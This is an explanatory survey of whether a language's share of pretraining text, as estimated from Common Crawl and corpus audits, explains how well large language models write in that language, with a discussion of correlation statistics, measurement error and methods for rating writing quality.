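# Does the amount of pretraining data in a language explain how well large language models write in it?

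## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing pieces that are likely to follow what came before. It learns what is likely from an enormous collection of existing writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind and work in dozens of languages, though not equally well. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) had more than fifty models translate English sentences into another language and back. The results kept most of the original meaning when the other language was German (an average score of 0.88 out of 1) and much less when it was Fijian (0.29).

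The usual explanation is that the models saw far more German than Fijian. Shana Lynch's *How AI is leaving non-English speakers behind* (Stanford, 2025) says "The main culprit is data." *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) says that the imbalance in web data "directly translates into" gaps in performance. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* (2026) agrees that people often name data scarcity as a key reason, but adds that many languages lack the more basic digital foundations needed to build a training dataset.

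People mean different things by this explanation, and some versions need much more evidence than others. Knowing roughly how text gets into a model makes the differences easier to see.

### How a model learns a language from text

A new model starts with random parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model works through a large body of text and predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly after each error. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that the model handles as one unit. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the pretraining text of current models at trillions of words. The model learns the patterns of a language, such as Finnish vowel harmony or the preposition that goes with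 a Spanish verb, from examples rather than from programmed rules.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers change this in post-training, where they train the model on sample answers, then reward it for answers that a judge, often another model, prefers. Post-training uses a tiny amount of text compared with pretraining, yet it affects how the model writes. In the experiments in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025), even a little machine-translated text at this stage made the final model measurably less fluent.

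Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied public web pages since 2008 and makes the copies available for free. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, and the November 2026 release holds 2.2 billion pages. A Mozilla Foundation study cited by Common Crawl found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. The crawl is very uneven across languages. In the shares that Burkert and colleagues use, English makes up 41% of it, German 6%, Nepali 0.05% and Fijian 0.0001%.

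Researchers often use these percentages as a proxy for the amount of text a model was trained on, because most companies don't disclose that amount. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) found a gap between two commercial models in Hausa and Fongbe, two West African languages. A shortage of training text would fully account for the gap, but neither OpenAI nor Google discloses the language mix of its training data, so the paper could not test this explanation.

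Languages near the bottom of the list are called low-resource because they have little digital text, though studies use different cutoffs. The number of people who speak a language is a poor predictor of how much digital text it has. In Lynch's interview, the Stanford engineering professor Sanmi Koyejo contrasts Swahili, which has 200 million speakers but too little digitized material, with Welsh, which has far fewer speakers but extensive documentation.

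### Why more text should help, and why the help tapers off

A model that learns from examples should learn more from more examples. The clearest measurements come from grammar tests that use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one point, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The model gets a pair right when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing scores 50%.

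Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, ran a small model with 124 million parameters through an English test with 67 types of minimal pair. It scored 74.8% after twenty passes through 100 million tokens of pretraining data. The same design scored 80.1% with 10 billion tokens, a gain of about five points from a hundred times as much text. A model of similar size, which they list with a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, scored 80.0%. Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters and more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 84.2%, though some of that gain must come from its size.

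In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) trained related models on one million, ten million, 100 million and one billion words. The models learned most of the grammatical and semantic features tested with ten to 100 million words, but needed far more to learn commonsense knowledge and the other skills that typical language-understanding tasks require.

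So the curve rises steeply and then flattens, at a different point for each ability. A language with only a few million words online should be on the steep part, where extra text matters a lot, and German on the flat part. This is an inference, because the experiments used English and tested recognition more than writing. Bazin and colleagues also report a general objection to minimal pairs, that the probability a model gives a sentence depends mainly on its meaning.

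### The idea before chatbots

The observation that language technology works badly for most languages is older than today's models. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted the world's languages into six classes by their number of labelled datasets in two research catalogues and their number of Wikipedia pages, which served as the measure of plain text. Class 0 holds 2,191 languages, 88% of the list, with about a billion speakers in total and virtually no digital text. Class 5 holds seven, including English, Spanish and Japanese, with 2.5 billion speakers. The paper opens with two unnamed languages of roughly similar size, with 29 million and 18 million native speakers. One has two million Wikipedia articles and the other has 5,500.

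Researchers still use these classes, but a class describes a language's resources, not how well any system handles it. When Joshi and colleagues discussed performance, they pointed to grammar. An earlier system for matching sentences across languages had an error rate of 61% between English and Amharic and 8% between English and Arabic, and they linked this to nine grammatical features of Amharic that no well-resourced language has. Amharic also has few resources, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of grammar from that of scarce resources.

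Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, looked directly at performance on six tasks, including translation, question answering and speech synthesis. They divided each language's score by the best score available, then weighted languages either equally or by number of speakers. Most tasks looked much better when weighted by speakers, because developers had served the big languages first. Word inflection was an exception. Systems for it were generally very good across more than 140 languages, which Blasi and colleagues attributed to small but carefully curated datasets. They also found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of speakers did.

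Both studies describe earlier systems, many of them built for a single task with its own data. They established that the inequality exists and is associated with money and resources, but could not establish how much of the inequality in a modern general-purpose model comes from pretraining text.

### Three readings of "volume explains quality"

The claim can mean any of the following.

- (a) Volume predicts the ranking. Someone who knows how much text in each language a model saw can predict fairly well in which languages it writes better.
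- (b) Adding text would improve the output. The same model, with more Fijian in its pretraining data, would write better Fijian.
- (c) Volume is the main cause and little else matters. Differences in volume account for most of the gap, and only more text will close it.

Burkert and colleagues claim only (a). They describe their result as a strong association and warn against treating it as an exact predictive relationship. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) addresses a related question and finds that the better a model commands a language, the less varied its writing in that language is. The study does not call this cause and effect because it only observed existing models.

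Others give evidence for one reading but conclude another. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) had ten models write training material in six languages and scored the material by how well smaller models learned from it. Scores were higher for languages that make up a larger share of Common Crawl. The paper concludes that a greater presence in pretraining data "enable[s]" models to produce better material. That conclusion is reading (b), but the evidence is for reading (a) and comes from only six languages.

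Reading (c) also has open defenders. Misra and colleagues write that without enough data "there is no workaround", but they assume that too little text leads to poor output rather than testing it. They measured the share of people who use AI in 147 countries, and estimate that it is about a fifth lower where a low-resource language dominates, after adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) offers more direct evidence. It reports results from a wug test, which asks models for the correct form of an invented word, and concludes that performance depends "primarily" on the quantity and representativeness of training data. However, the researchers used the size of the speaker community as their predictor, and they concede that it is an imperfect stand-in for training text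 and that their sample of languages was small.

### Correlation, R squared and the logarithmic scale

Evidence for (a) nearly always takes the form of a correlation coefficient. Pearson's coefficient, written $r$, measures how closely points on a graph follow a straight line. If $x_i$ is the amount of text in language $i$, $y_i$ the quality score, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ the averages over all languages, then

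$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1. Zero means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means that every point lies on a rising line.

Spearman's coefficient, written $\rho$, replaces each value with its rank and then applies Pearson's formula. It measures how well the two orderings agree and ignores how far apart the values are. For example, Russian ranks second in Common Crawl, but Misra and colleagues estimate that it has only about a tenth as much web text as English. That gap makes it less surprising that models in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) scored about ten points lower in Russian than in English on school mathematics problems, which test reasoning rather than writing.

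Small samples make either coefficient unreliable. With six languages, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. *Polyglot Teachers* also compared its scores with Joshi's resource classes and found a $\rho$ of 0.37, which was not significant. This leaves open whether the classes are useful.

Researchers usually take the logarithm of the data share before computing Pearson's coefficient. The largest share in the M-GATE list is about 400,000 times the smallest. On an ordinary axis, English would stand alone at one end, and Nepali and Fijian would fall on the same spot near zero, although Nepali has some 500 times more text. On a logarithmic axis, each step multiplies the amount by ten, so the whole range is visible. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) gives this wide range as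 the reason for taking logarithms of web search counts. Another reason is diminishing returns. If quality rises by similar amounts each time the text grows tenfold, the relationship is a straight line only on a logarithmic scale. Spearman's coefficient is the same either way because logarithms preserve order.

Taking logarithms also means that a language's share of the corpus and its volume give the same correlation, provided the corpus is the one the model learned from. Share is volume divided by the corpus total, so the logarithm of the share equals the logarithm of the volume minus a constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the correlation.

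R squared is the fraction of the variation in one quantity that a line fitted on another accounts for. With a single predictor, it equals the square of Pearson's correlation coefficient. Burkert and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 between the logarithm of Common Crawl share and translation score, so R squared is 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.74. Because 26% of the variation remains unexplained, errors in predicting a language's score from its share would still be about half as large (the square root of 0.26 is 0.51) as the errors from guessing the average score every time.

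### What a correlation leaves open

A predictor can "explain" 74% of the variance in the statistical sense without explaining the outcome in the everyday sense. The calculation is symmetrical, so translation scores also "explain" 74% of the variance in languages' shares of Common Crawl, even though a model's skill in Fijian doesn't determine how many Fijian web pages exist.

A third factor could also drive both the amount of text and the quality of the writing. Richer language communities, for example, may put more text online and attract more attention from developers. Ranking languages by volume would then give the correct order, and reading (a) would hold, even if extra text did little by itself.

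To establish (b), an experiment has to change only the training text. Renduchintala and Bhatia did this on a small scale in English. For each of the nine sentence patterns on which their small model scored below chance, they replaced 1% of the 100 million training tokens with synthetic text that contained about 3,000 sentences of that pattern. The model, the settings and the total number of tokens stayed the same. Scores rose on eight of the nine patterns, in one case from 20.9% to 69.4%. A control run with 1% random synthetic text scored 17.0% on that pattern, so the added examples, not synthetic text as such, caused the improvement. The equivalent experiment for (b) would train copies of one model that differ only in how much Fijian they receive.

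The same experiment also counts against (c), at least for grammar. The total amount of text stayed the same, so the gains came from what the text contained. On one pattern, the small model trained with targeted sentences scored 78.9%, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6%.

If (c) holds between languages, models should write about equally well in two languages with equal volume, and changing anything else, such as how the tokenizer splits words, should make little difference. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* and concluded that gaps between languages often shrink when researchers equalize how text is split into tokens, how it is encoded and how much of it the model sees. The last of these is volume, so their conclusion is compatible with (b), but the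 other two make it hard to reconcile with (c). However, much of the work they cover measures how well models predict text, which is only indirect evidence of how their writing reads to a native speaker.

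## How do researchers estimate how much text a model saw in each language?

Testing the claim requires knowing how much text a model learned from in each language, but few developers publish those figures. Meta did for Llama 2 in 2023. For other models, researchers most often use a language's share of Common Crawl as a substitute. Some instead count words in cleaned public corpora, and a few try to work out the mix of languages in the training data from the finished model. These estimates are all least accurate for the languages with the least text.

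### How Common Crawl counts languages

Common Crawl's language figures come from Compact Language Detector 2 (CLD2), which it has used since August 2018, according to Thom Vaughan, an engineer there. Common Crawl runs CLD2 on HTML pages, not on PDFs or other files. CLD2 recognizes 160 languages and returns up to three for each page, but the published statistics count only the first. A Tagalog article surrounded by English menus and advertisements therefore counts as either Tagalog or English.

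The table below compares two measurements of Common Crawl with Meta's list for Llama 2. In the first column, Burkert and colleagues report the percentage of pages in the March 2026 crawl that CLD2 assigned to each language. Their list omits Russian, so that figure comes from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), whose other shares are within about one percentage point of theirs. The second column comes from *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, for which Sho Takase and Ukyo Honda sampled 100,000 Common Crawl documents longer than 1,000 characters and identified their languages with a different program, fastText. The third column shows the Llama 2 mix as Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues reproduce it in *MEXA* (2024).

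| Language | Pages in the crawl (%) | Documents over 1,000 characters (%) | Llama 2 training text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.1 | 43.0 | 89.70 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 9.8 | 0.13 |
| German | 6.0 | 6.4 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 5.7 | 4.2 | 0.10 |
| Chinese | 5.0 | 4.1 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 4.7 | 5.1 | 0.13 |
| French | 4.6 | 5.1 | 0.16 |
| Portuguese | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.09 |
| Polish | 2.0 | – | 0.09 |
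| Czech | 1.2 | – | 0.03 |
| Korean | 0.8 | – | 0.06 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | – | not listed (0.005 or less) |

These are shares of what the crawler collected, which differs from the web as a whole. W3Techs (2026), which counts each website once regardless of how many pages it has, puts English at 49.7% of websites. Common Crawl says its data has always been biased towards English, and since October 2024 volunteers have helped it add more than 4,700 non-English addresses to the crawler's starting points. This bias matters little for estimating what models were trained on, because many developers take their text from the same crawl.

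### Pages, bytes and tokens

Page counts measure text only roughly, because a page may contain anything from a single caption to a whole novel. The November 2026 crawl holds 382 tebibytes for its 2.2 billion pages, or about 190 kilobytes per page. That would be about 30,000 words if it were all English prose, but most of it is the code that lays out the page.

Leaving out short documents changes the ranking. Japanese is ahead of Spanish and French by page count but behind both among documents of over 1,000 characters, while Russian gains three points. Some of the change comes from the different identifier and date, and some probably comes from the writing system. A Japanese character carries more information than a Latin letter, so a complete Japanese article can fall below 1,000 characters when its French translation would exceed it.

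Counting bytes, the units of computer storage, also distorts comparisons between languages. In UTF-8, the standard encoding on the web, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and most Chinese, Japanese and Hindi characters three. A Russian text therefore takes up nearly twice as much space as an English one with the same number of letters. Token counts depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces for the model. If it cuts one language's words into smaller pieces, the same amount of writing produces more tokens, so the count overstates how much text the model saw in that language.

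The choice of unit can also change the corpus itself. *TokEval* (2026), a study of tokenizers, describes a training mix that covers 30 languages besides English. The mix's designers weighted each language by its number of characters in a public corpus, then drew whole documents according to those weights. This counted document length twice, because longer documents raised a language's weight and also added more text each time one was drawn. Russian's share of the bytes in these 30 languages rose from 32.9% in the public corpus to 54.2% in the mix.

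### What happens between the crawl and the model

Developers process web crawls before training on them. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues describe a typical sequence of steps in *FineWeb2* (2025), a public corpus made by the AI company Hugging Face. They started with 96 crawls from 2013 to 2024, removed adult sites and extracted the readable text. The language identifier fastText classed about 40% of the documents as English, and the other 60% went to a second identifier, GlotLID, which has labels for 1,880 languages.

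A language identifier gives each label a confidence score, and corpus builders choose the minimum score for keeping a document. Two older corpora used the same cutoff for every language, 50% for CC-100 and 70% for mC4. Penedo and colleagues set a separate cutoff for each language. Cutoffs above 80% worked best for Arabic and Russian. For Swahili, the best cutoff was about 30%, and even that removed almost 65% of the documents labelled Swahili. A language's share of a corpus therefore depends partly on the confidence scores its documents tend to receive.

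The team then kept one copy from each group of nearly identical documents and filtered out poor text. One filter rejected any document with fewer than two of the language's most common words. Finally, the team put some duplicates back, repeating a document up to ten times if documents with a similar number of copies had tended to pass the filters. Each step improved the models trained on the result but also moved the corpus further from the page counts. The finished corpus has text in 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 of them have at least 10,000 documents.

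Developers then combine web text with other material, such as books and program code. In the *TokEval* mix, English web pages supply 36.9% of the bytes, pages in other languages 33.4%, mathematics 16% and code 13.6%. Translated text can change the balance even more. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) is a public collection of about 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, all machine-translated from 155 million English documents. Crawl statistics would not show whether a developer had trained on it.

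The mix of languages in a model's training corpus can be very different from the mix in the crawl. The crawl has about seven English pages for every German one, but Llama 2's corpus had more than 500 times as much English as German. Swedish, which isn't among the ten most common languages in the crawl, came third after English in Llama 2's corpus, ahead of Chinese and Spanish. The language of another 8.38% of the corpus was unidentified, and part of that text was code.

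If a developer favored English by cutting every other language by the same factor, the correlation among those other languages would not change, just as it doesn't when volume is replaced by share. The surplus of English therefore affects that correlation only if the cuts were uneven. Eleven non-English languages appear in both Burkert and colleagues' list and Llama 2's. Dividing each language's share in the first by its share in the second gives reductions ranging from about 12-fold for Finnish to about 57-fold for Japanese. This comparison is rough because the crawl figures are from 2026 and Meta's corpus is older.

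Arabic's share fell more, by at least 130-fold from the crawl to Llama 2's pretraining data, since Meta listed every language above 0.005% and Arabic was not on the list. Kargaran and colleagues name eight other languages that are common on the web but missing from the list: Turkish, Persian, Greek, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi, Slovak and Lithuanian. Six of the nine use non-Latin scripts, and the researchers suggest that developers may have deliberately made such languages less prominent. For Llama 2, the crawl is therefore a fair guide to the order of most large European and East Asian languages but a poor one for Arabic or Hindi.

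### Working backwards from the model

Takase and Honda estimate each language's share of a model's training data without information from the developer. A pretrained model generates text that resembles its training data, so the languages in text sampled without a prompt should appear in roughly the same proportions as in that data. They gave each model only the marker that opens a new document, sampled 100,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens, and identified the language of each sequence with fastText.

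To check the method they compared its output with Meta's list, using Kendall's rank correlation. This takes every pair of languages and asks whether both lists put the pair in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The coefficient was 0.77 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 0.80 for the 13-billion-parameter version. Ignoring ties, this means the estimate ordered 88% to 90% of the pairs correctly. Two more runs of the larger model, with different random seeds, gave lower coefficients of 0.70 and 0.71. Coefficients were also lower for three models whose training text is public, at 0.61 and 0.63 for two sizes of the Japanese model LLM-jp and 0.71 for OLMo. The method also worked less well on Llama 2 after post-training, with a coefficient of about 0.6, so Takase and Honda applied it only to pretrained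 models.

Takase and Honda estimate that 92.3% of Llama 3.1's training data was English, which leaves 7.7% that was not. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) similarly puts the multilingual part of Llama 3's training data at 8%.

Their estimates for newer models show that the language mix depends on the company's choices as much as on what is on the web. English makes up 74.9% of the estimated mix for Google's Gemma 3 and 73.4% for Alibaba's Qwen 3, compared with 43% of their crawl sample. Chinese makes up 22.8% for Qwen 3 and 3.1% for Gemma 3, while Spanish makes up 0.6% for Qwen 3 and 6.2% for Gemma 3. Burkert and colleagues had to use one list of crawl shares for more than fifty models, although no single list can fit both Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.

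The method can't help with the smallest languages. A language that makes up 0.01% of a model's training text should appear in about ten of 100,000 sequences, give or take three. At Fijian's crawl share of 0.0001%, the expected number is one tenth of a sequence. The crawl shares of German and Fijian differ by nearly five orders of magnitude, and the method gives little information about languages in roughly the bottom two, so anyone studying Fijian or Dzongkha has to use crawl data instead.

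In 2024, Jonathan Hayase and colleagues proposed a different method, which infers the mixture of languages from the tokenizer. Many companies release the tokenizer even when they keep the training text secret. Developers usually build a tokenizer by starting with single bytes and repeatedly joining the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a body of text. The finished tokenizer stores these joins in order, which shows which letter combinations were more frequent than others. Given sample text in each language, a program can search for the mixture that would have produced that order. But this estimates the mixture in the text used to build the tokenizer, and a developer may train the model on different text.

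### Errors that fall hardest on small languages

Programs that identify a text's language work well on clean text in big languages, but web text is harder. In *CommonLID* (2026), Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues tested eight of these programs on more than 370,000 lines of web text in 109 languages, labelled by native speakers and other volunteers. They scored each program by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a program misses text in a language or wrongly assigns other text to that language. CLD2, the program behind Common Crawl's figures, had the best average on the languages it covers, at 79.3, but it covers only 68 of the 109 and averaged 49.5 across all of them. GlotLID scored 96.5 on a standard set of clean sentences and 68.6 on the web text, again counting only the languages it covers.

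Language identifiers can make strange mistakes. In examples from the announcement of Common Crawl's *CommonLID* benchmark (2026), existing identifiers labelled an English footnote about the names of Nigerian states as Dagbani, a language of Ghana, and some French headings from a lodging review as Maltese.

If a small share of French pages are mislabeled as Maltese, they can outnumber the real Maltese pages while hardly changing the count for French. On test data in 1,351 languages, GlotLID, a good language identifier, wrongly assigned text to a given language 0.006% of the time on average. In a crawl of 2.2 billion pages, that rate would put about 132,000 false pages under each label. For a language with 2,000 genuine pages, 98% of the corpus would be in other languages. The calculation is crude, because errors cluster among related languages and corpus builders discard doubtful labels, but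 it gives the right order of magnitude. Penedo and colleagues found that false positives from a related, larger language sometimes made up more than 90% of a small language's data. By their measure, about a third of some 1,900 languages had contamination above 10% before the researchers removed documents that contained none of the language's distinctive words.

Kreutzer and colleagues audited large multilingual datasets in 2022 and found many of the automatic language labels inaccurate, as Ortiz Suarez and colleagues report. In 2023, Kudugunta and colleagues released *MADLAD-400*, an audited collection of Common Crawl text in 419 languages. They published noisy and cleaned versions, and warned that the cleaned one may leave out usable text. The estimate of how much data a small language has therefore depends on which version a researcher counts.

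Corpora for large languages also contain mislabeled text, but usually a smaller share of it. *AraT5* (2021) examined a million paragraphs from the Arabic part of mC4 and classed 13.59% as something other than Arabic, mostly English, French or computer code. Removing that text lowers the estimate for Arabic by less than 0.1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, compared with a drop of 1 for a corpus that is 90% mislabeled.

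Correctly labelled text can also be of limited use. For 70% of the language and script combinations in FineWeb2, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Word and page counts don't distinguish scripture from conversation, although a model trained mostly on scripture has seen few examples of how people write to each other.

### What random error does to a correlation

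Suppose that the errors are random, so that some languages' shares come out too high and others too low with no connection to their real volume or to how well models write in them. Such errors make a correlation look weaker than it is. Let $T$ be the logarithm of the true volume, $E$ the error, and $X = T + E$ the proxy that the researcher has. The random error adds nothing, on average, to the top of Pearson's formula, which measures how far the proxy and the quality score move together. It does add to the spread of the proxy, which is in the bottom. This gives

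$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}, \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T) + \operatorname{Var}(E)}$$

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Reliability is the fraction of the proxy's variation that is real. If the true correlation is 0.95 and the reliability is 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.95 × 0.894 ≈ 0.85, and R squared falls from 0.90 to 0.72. Someone who took the lower figure at face value would go looking for other causes to explain 28% of the variation, when most of that is bad measurement.

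The formula can also be used in reverse to find the minimum reliability of the crawl shares. Burkert and colleagues observed a correlation of 0.86, and no true correlation can exceed 1, so the reliability of their crawl shares must be at least 0.86 squared, or 0.74, if the errors are random and we ignore chance in the choice of languages. Across the 29 languages into which their models translated, the logarithm of the crawl share has a standard deviation of about 1.5, so even a reliability of 0.8 corresponds to a typical error of a factor of four or five. Crawl share can be that inaccurate for individual languages and still be a good proxy across all 29, because the shares vary so widely.

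Rough estimates of text volume are not good enough for comparing languages with similar amounts of text. The seven largest non-English languages in the list, from German down to Polish, differ so little that the standard deviation of their log10 volumes is only 0.18. If the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.3, error would account for about 40% of the variance and reduce reliability to 0.6. Counting bytes instead of pages can easily change the estimates by that much, although the choice hardly matters when comparing German with Fijian. A weak correlation in a study of a few well-resourced languages is therefore poor evidence that volume doesn't matter.

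### Errors that follow a pattern

Many of the errors described above are not random, so the formula does not apply to them. Their effect depends on whether the proxy's errors correlate with quality.

Burkert and colleagues warn that CLD2 probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. If models also write these languages badly for a separate reason, such as a tokenizer that splits them into fragments, the undercount will make the correlation between crawl share and writing scores too strong. Korean and Arabic may have the opposite effect. Both have fewer pages in the crawl than Czech or Indonesian, but Burkert and colleagues place them in the top tier because the leading developers invest specially in them. If some of that investment goes into extra pretraining text, the crawl understates how much text the models were trained on in two languages they handle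 well, which makes the correlation too weak.

According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the proportion of Common Crawl pages that AI has written or edited has grown faster among English-only pages than among pages entirely in other languages, by 3.0 percentage points a year at first and 6.0 more recently. Page counts include these pages, so English's share of pages in recent crawls increasingly overstates its share of human writing.

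Patterns in a proxy's errors can change the observed correlation considerably. If a proxy has a reliability of 0.8, as before, and its errors correlate at 0.5 with writing quality but not with true volume, a true correlation of 0.70 between volume and quality appears as 0.85. A true correlation of 0.95 also appears as 0.85 when the errors are random. If the errors instead correlate at −0.3 with quality, a true correlation of 0.95 appears as 0.72. Researchers can't tell which of these situations applies from the observed coefficient alone.

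## How can writing quality be compared between languages?

The correlation also requires a quality score for each language. Comparing German with Fijian fairly requires a test that works the same way in both, but their grammars differ and hardly anyone reads both. Researchers have tried human ratings, sentence pairs, round-trip translation, and language models as judges. These methods measure different things, so writing in a language can score well on one and badly on another.

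### Four kinds of quality

Fluency is how grammatical and natural a text reads to a native speaker, whatever its content. Grammatical correctness is stricter: it means following the codified rules of a language, which native speakers often break. Standard Finnish, for example, requires *Thaimaahan* for "to Thailand". When Burkert and colleagues gave five models a sentence with the incorrect *Thaimaaseen*, three did not identify the error.

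Preserved meaning matters when a text must be faithful to another text, as a translation must be to its original. A fluent translation can still give the wrong number or blame the wrong person. Cultural fit is whether the content suits its setting. In *Multilingual in Name Only?*, Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked three models for Urdu stories set in Pakistan. One story put yellow wallpaper in a Punjabi village house, although rural Pakistani homes almost never have wallpaper.

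There is no agreed list of the qualities that make writing good. *MTQ-Eval* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2025) includes the logical flow of a passage and how easy it is to understand.

### Why multiple-choice tests measure none of them directly

Developers often report a model's multilingual ability as its score on exam questions in many languages. If the questions are multiple-choice, the model answers with a letter, so the score doesn't measure how well it writes. A model that reads Swahili well but writes it badly could still score highly.

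In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) tested three openly available models, each with and without extended reasoning, on INCLUDE, a multiple-choice test of regional knowledge with questions native to each language. The ranking of these six configurations was close to their ranking on an English knowledge test, with a rank correlation of 0.83. It did not match their ranking on LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. That correlation was −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with only six configurations.

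In Bengali and Chinese, more than 96% of one model's wrong answers came from missing facts and very few from misreading the question. A model may therefore score low in Bengali only because it knows too little about Bangladesh.

### Human ratings

The most direct method is to ask native speakers. For *MultiWikiQA* (Smart, 2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote questions about Wikipedia articles in 306 languages, and 156 people recruited through social media rated the questions in 30 of those languages. Each survey showed 50 questions, with ratings from one to three stars. One star meant that a question didn't sound natural at all, two that it sounded mostly natural but one part looked wrong, and three that it sounded natural. The average was above two stars in all 30 languages, including Faroese, Udmurt and Kara-Kalpak, which have fewer than a million native speakers each.

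This is good evidence that the model could write a readable question in some quite small languages, but much weaker evidence that it writes these languages equally well. With an average just above two, most questions could still have a visible flaw. The task was also easier than free writing, because the model was given a whole article in the language when it wrote the first version of each question and could borrow words and spellings from it.

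Each language also had only about five raters on average, and nobody rated all the languages. If the Icelandic raters were stricter than the Danish ones, Icelandic text would score lower than Danish text of the same quality. Suppose that raters' personal averages have a standard deviation of 0.3 stars. The average of five raters then has a standard error of 0.3/√5 ≈ 0.13, and the difference between two languages has a standard error of about 0.19. Two languages would have to be nearly 0.4 stars apart before chance became an unlikely explanation, on a scale where one star separates "mostly natural" from "natural".

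Raters of the same language can disagree too. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) had three models write in six Southeast Asian languages and asked two people per language to rate 810 texts from 1 to 5. The correlation between the two raters' scores was 0.77 for Acehnese but only 0.37 for Javanese. Dialect contributed to the low agreement on Javanese. In one of the experiments, the models worked from a dictionary that mainly represents the Yogyakarta variety, and a rater who speaks the Arekan dialect found valid words unfamiliar.

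Human ratings can still reveal very large differences between languages despite these problems. When models were given only a topic, their five-word sentences received an average rating of 4.99 in Indonesian and 1.79 in Hitu, a language of eastern Indonesia. Differences in how strictly raters score are unlikely to explain a gap of three points on a scale of 1 to 5. However, ratings of this kind can't show whether models write better in Danish or Icelandic.

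### What a fluency rating leaves out

Ratings of single sentences also miss faults that appear only over several pages or that depend on knowledge of the setting. Adeeba and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 to each write a 2,000-word story for each of 31 titles, and a native speaker marked the errors in all 93 stories. Four other native speakers marked 60 of the stories again and largely agreed with the first.

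The models' Urdu prose was fluent on the surface, but grammatical errors were its most common fault. Many involved features that English lacks, such as a particle that Urdu adds to the subject when a completed action has an object. Other mistakes occurred in sentences that were grammatical on their own. The models often confused kinship terms, such as Urdu's separate words for a brother's son and a sister's son. DeepSeek's stories sometimes introduced a female character and then gave her masculine verbs several sentences later. One story had a Muslim character cremated, although Muslims traditionally bury their dead.

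The models also took titles literally. Ismat Chughtai's 1942 story "The Quilt" uses its title as a metaphor for hidden lesbian desire. Given the same title, Qwen wrote about an actual quilt and used the word 35 times. A reader who rated each sentence separately for naturalness might not notice this problem.

GPT-5.5 proofread 15 of the stories, and its corrections matched about 90% of the grammar, spelling and spacing errors that the human annotators had marked. But it left the cremation and an American-style "gas station" in place. Cultural fit therefore seems to be a separate problem from grammar, at least in Urdu.

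Marking errors gives far more detail than a star rating, but the totals are hard to compare between languages. Urdu verbs and adjectives change with gender, so an Urdu sentence has more places where an agreement error can occur than an English one. A higher number of errors per page could therefore come from worse writing or from a grammar that allows more errors.

### Minimal pairs

Testing a model with minimal pairs, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", requires no rater, because a model assigns a probability to any sentence. It does so one token at a time, and the probability of the whole sentence is the product

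$$P(\text{sentence}) = \prod_i P(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

where $t_i$ is the $i$-th token and each factor is the probability of that token given the ones before it.

"The keys to the cabinet are missing" and "The keys to the cabinet is missing" begin with the same five words, so a model gives those words the same probability in both sentences. If it then gives "are" a probability of 0.20 and "is" 0.05, and "missing" is equally likely after either, the first sentence is four times as probable as the second and the model passes. The pair is a fair test because a model that used only the nearest noun, "cabinet", would give "is" the higher probability.

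The minimal-pair method takes little compute and works on a pretrained model that can't yet follow instructions, so it is useful for training experiments. Collections such as MultiBLiMP extend it to many languages. But it tests knowledge of grammar, not written output. A model can assign a higher probability to the correct verb form in every pair and still write stilted paragraphs, or switch to a larger language when asked to write in a small one.

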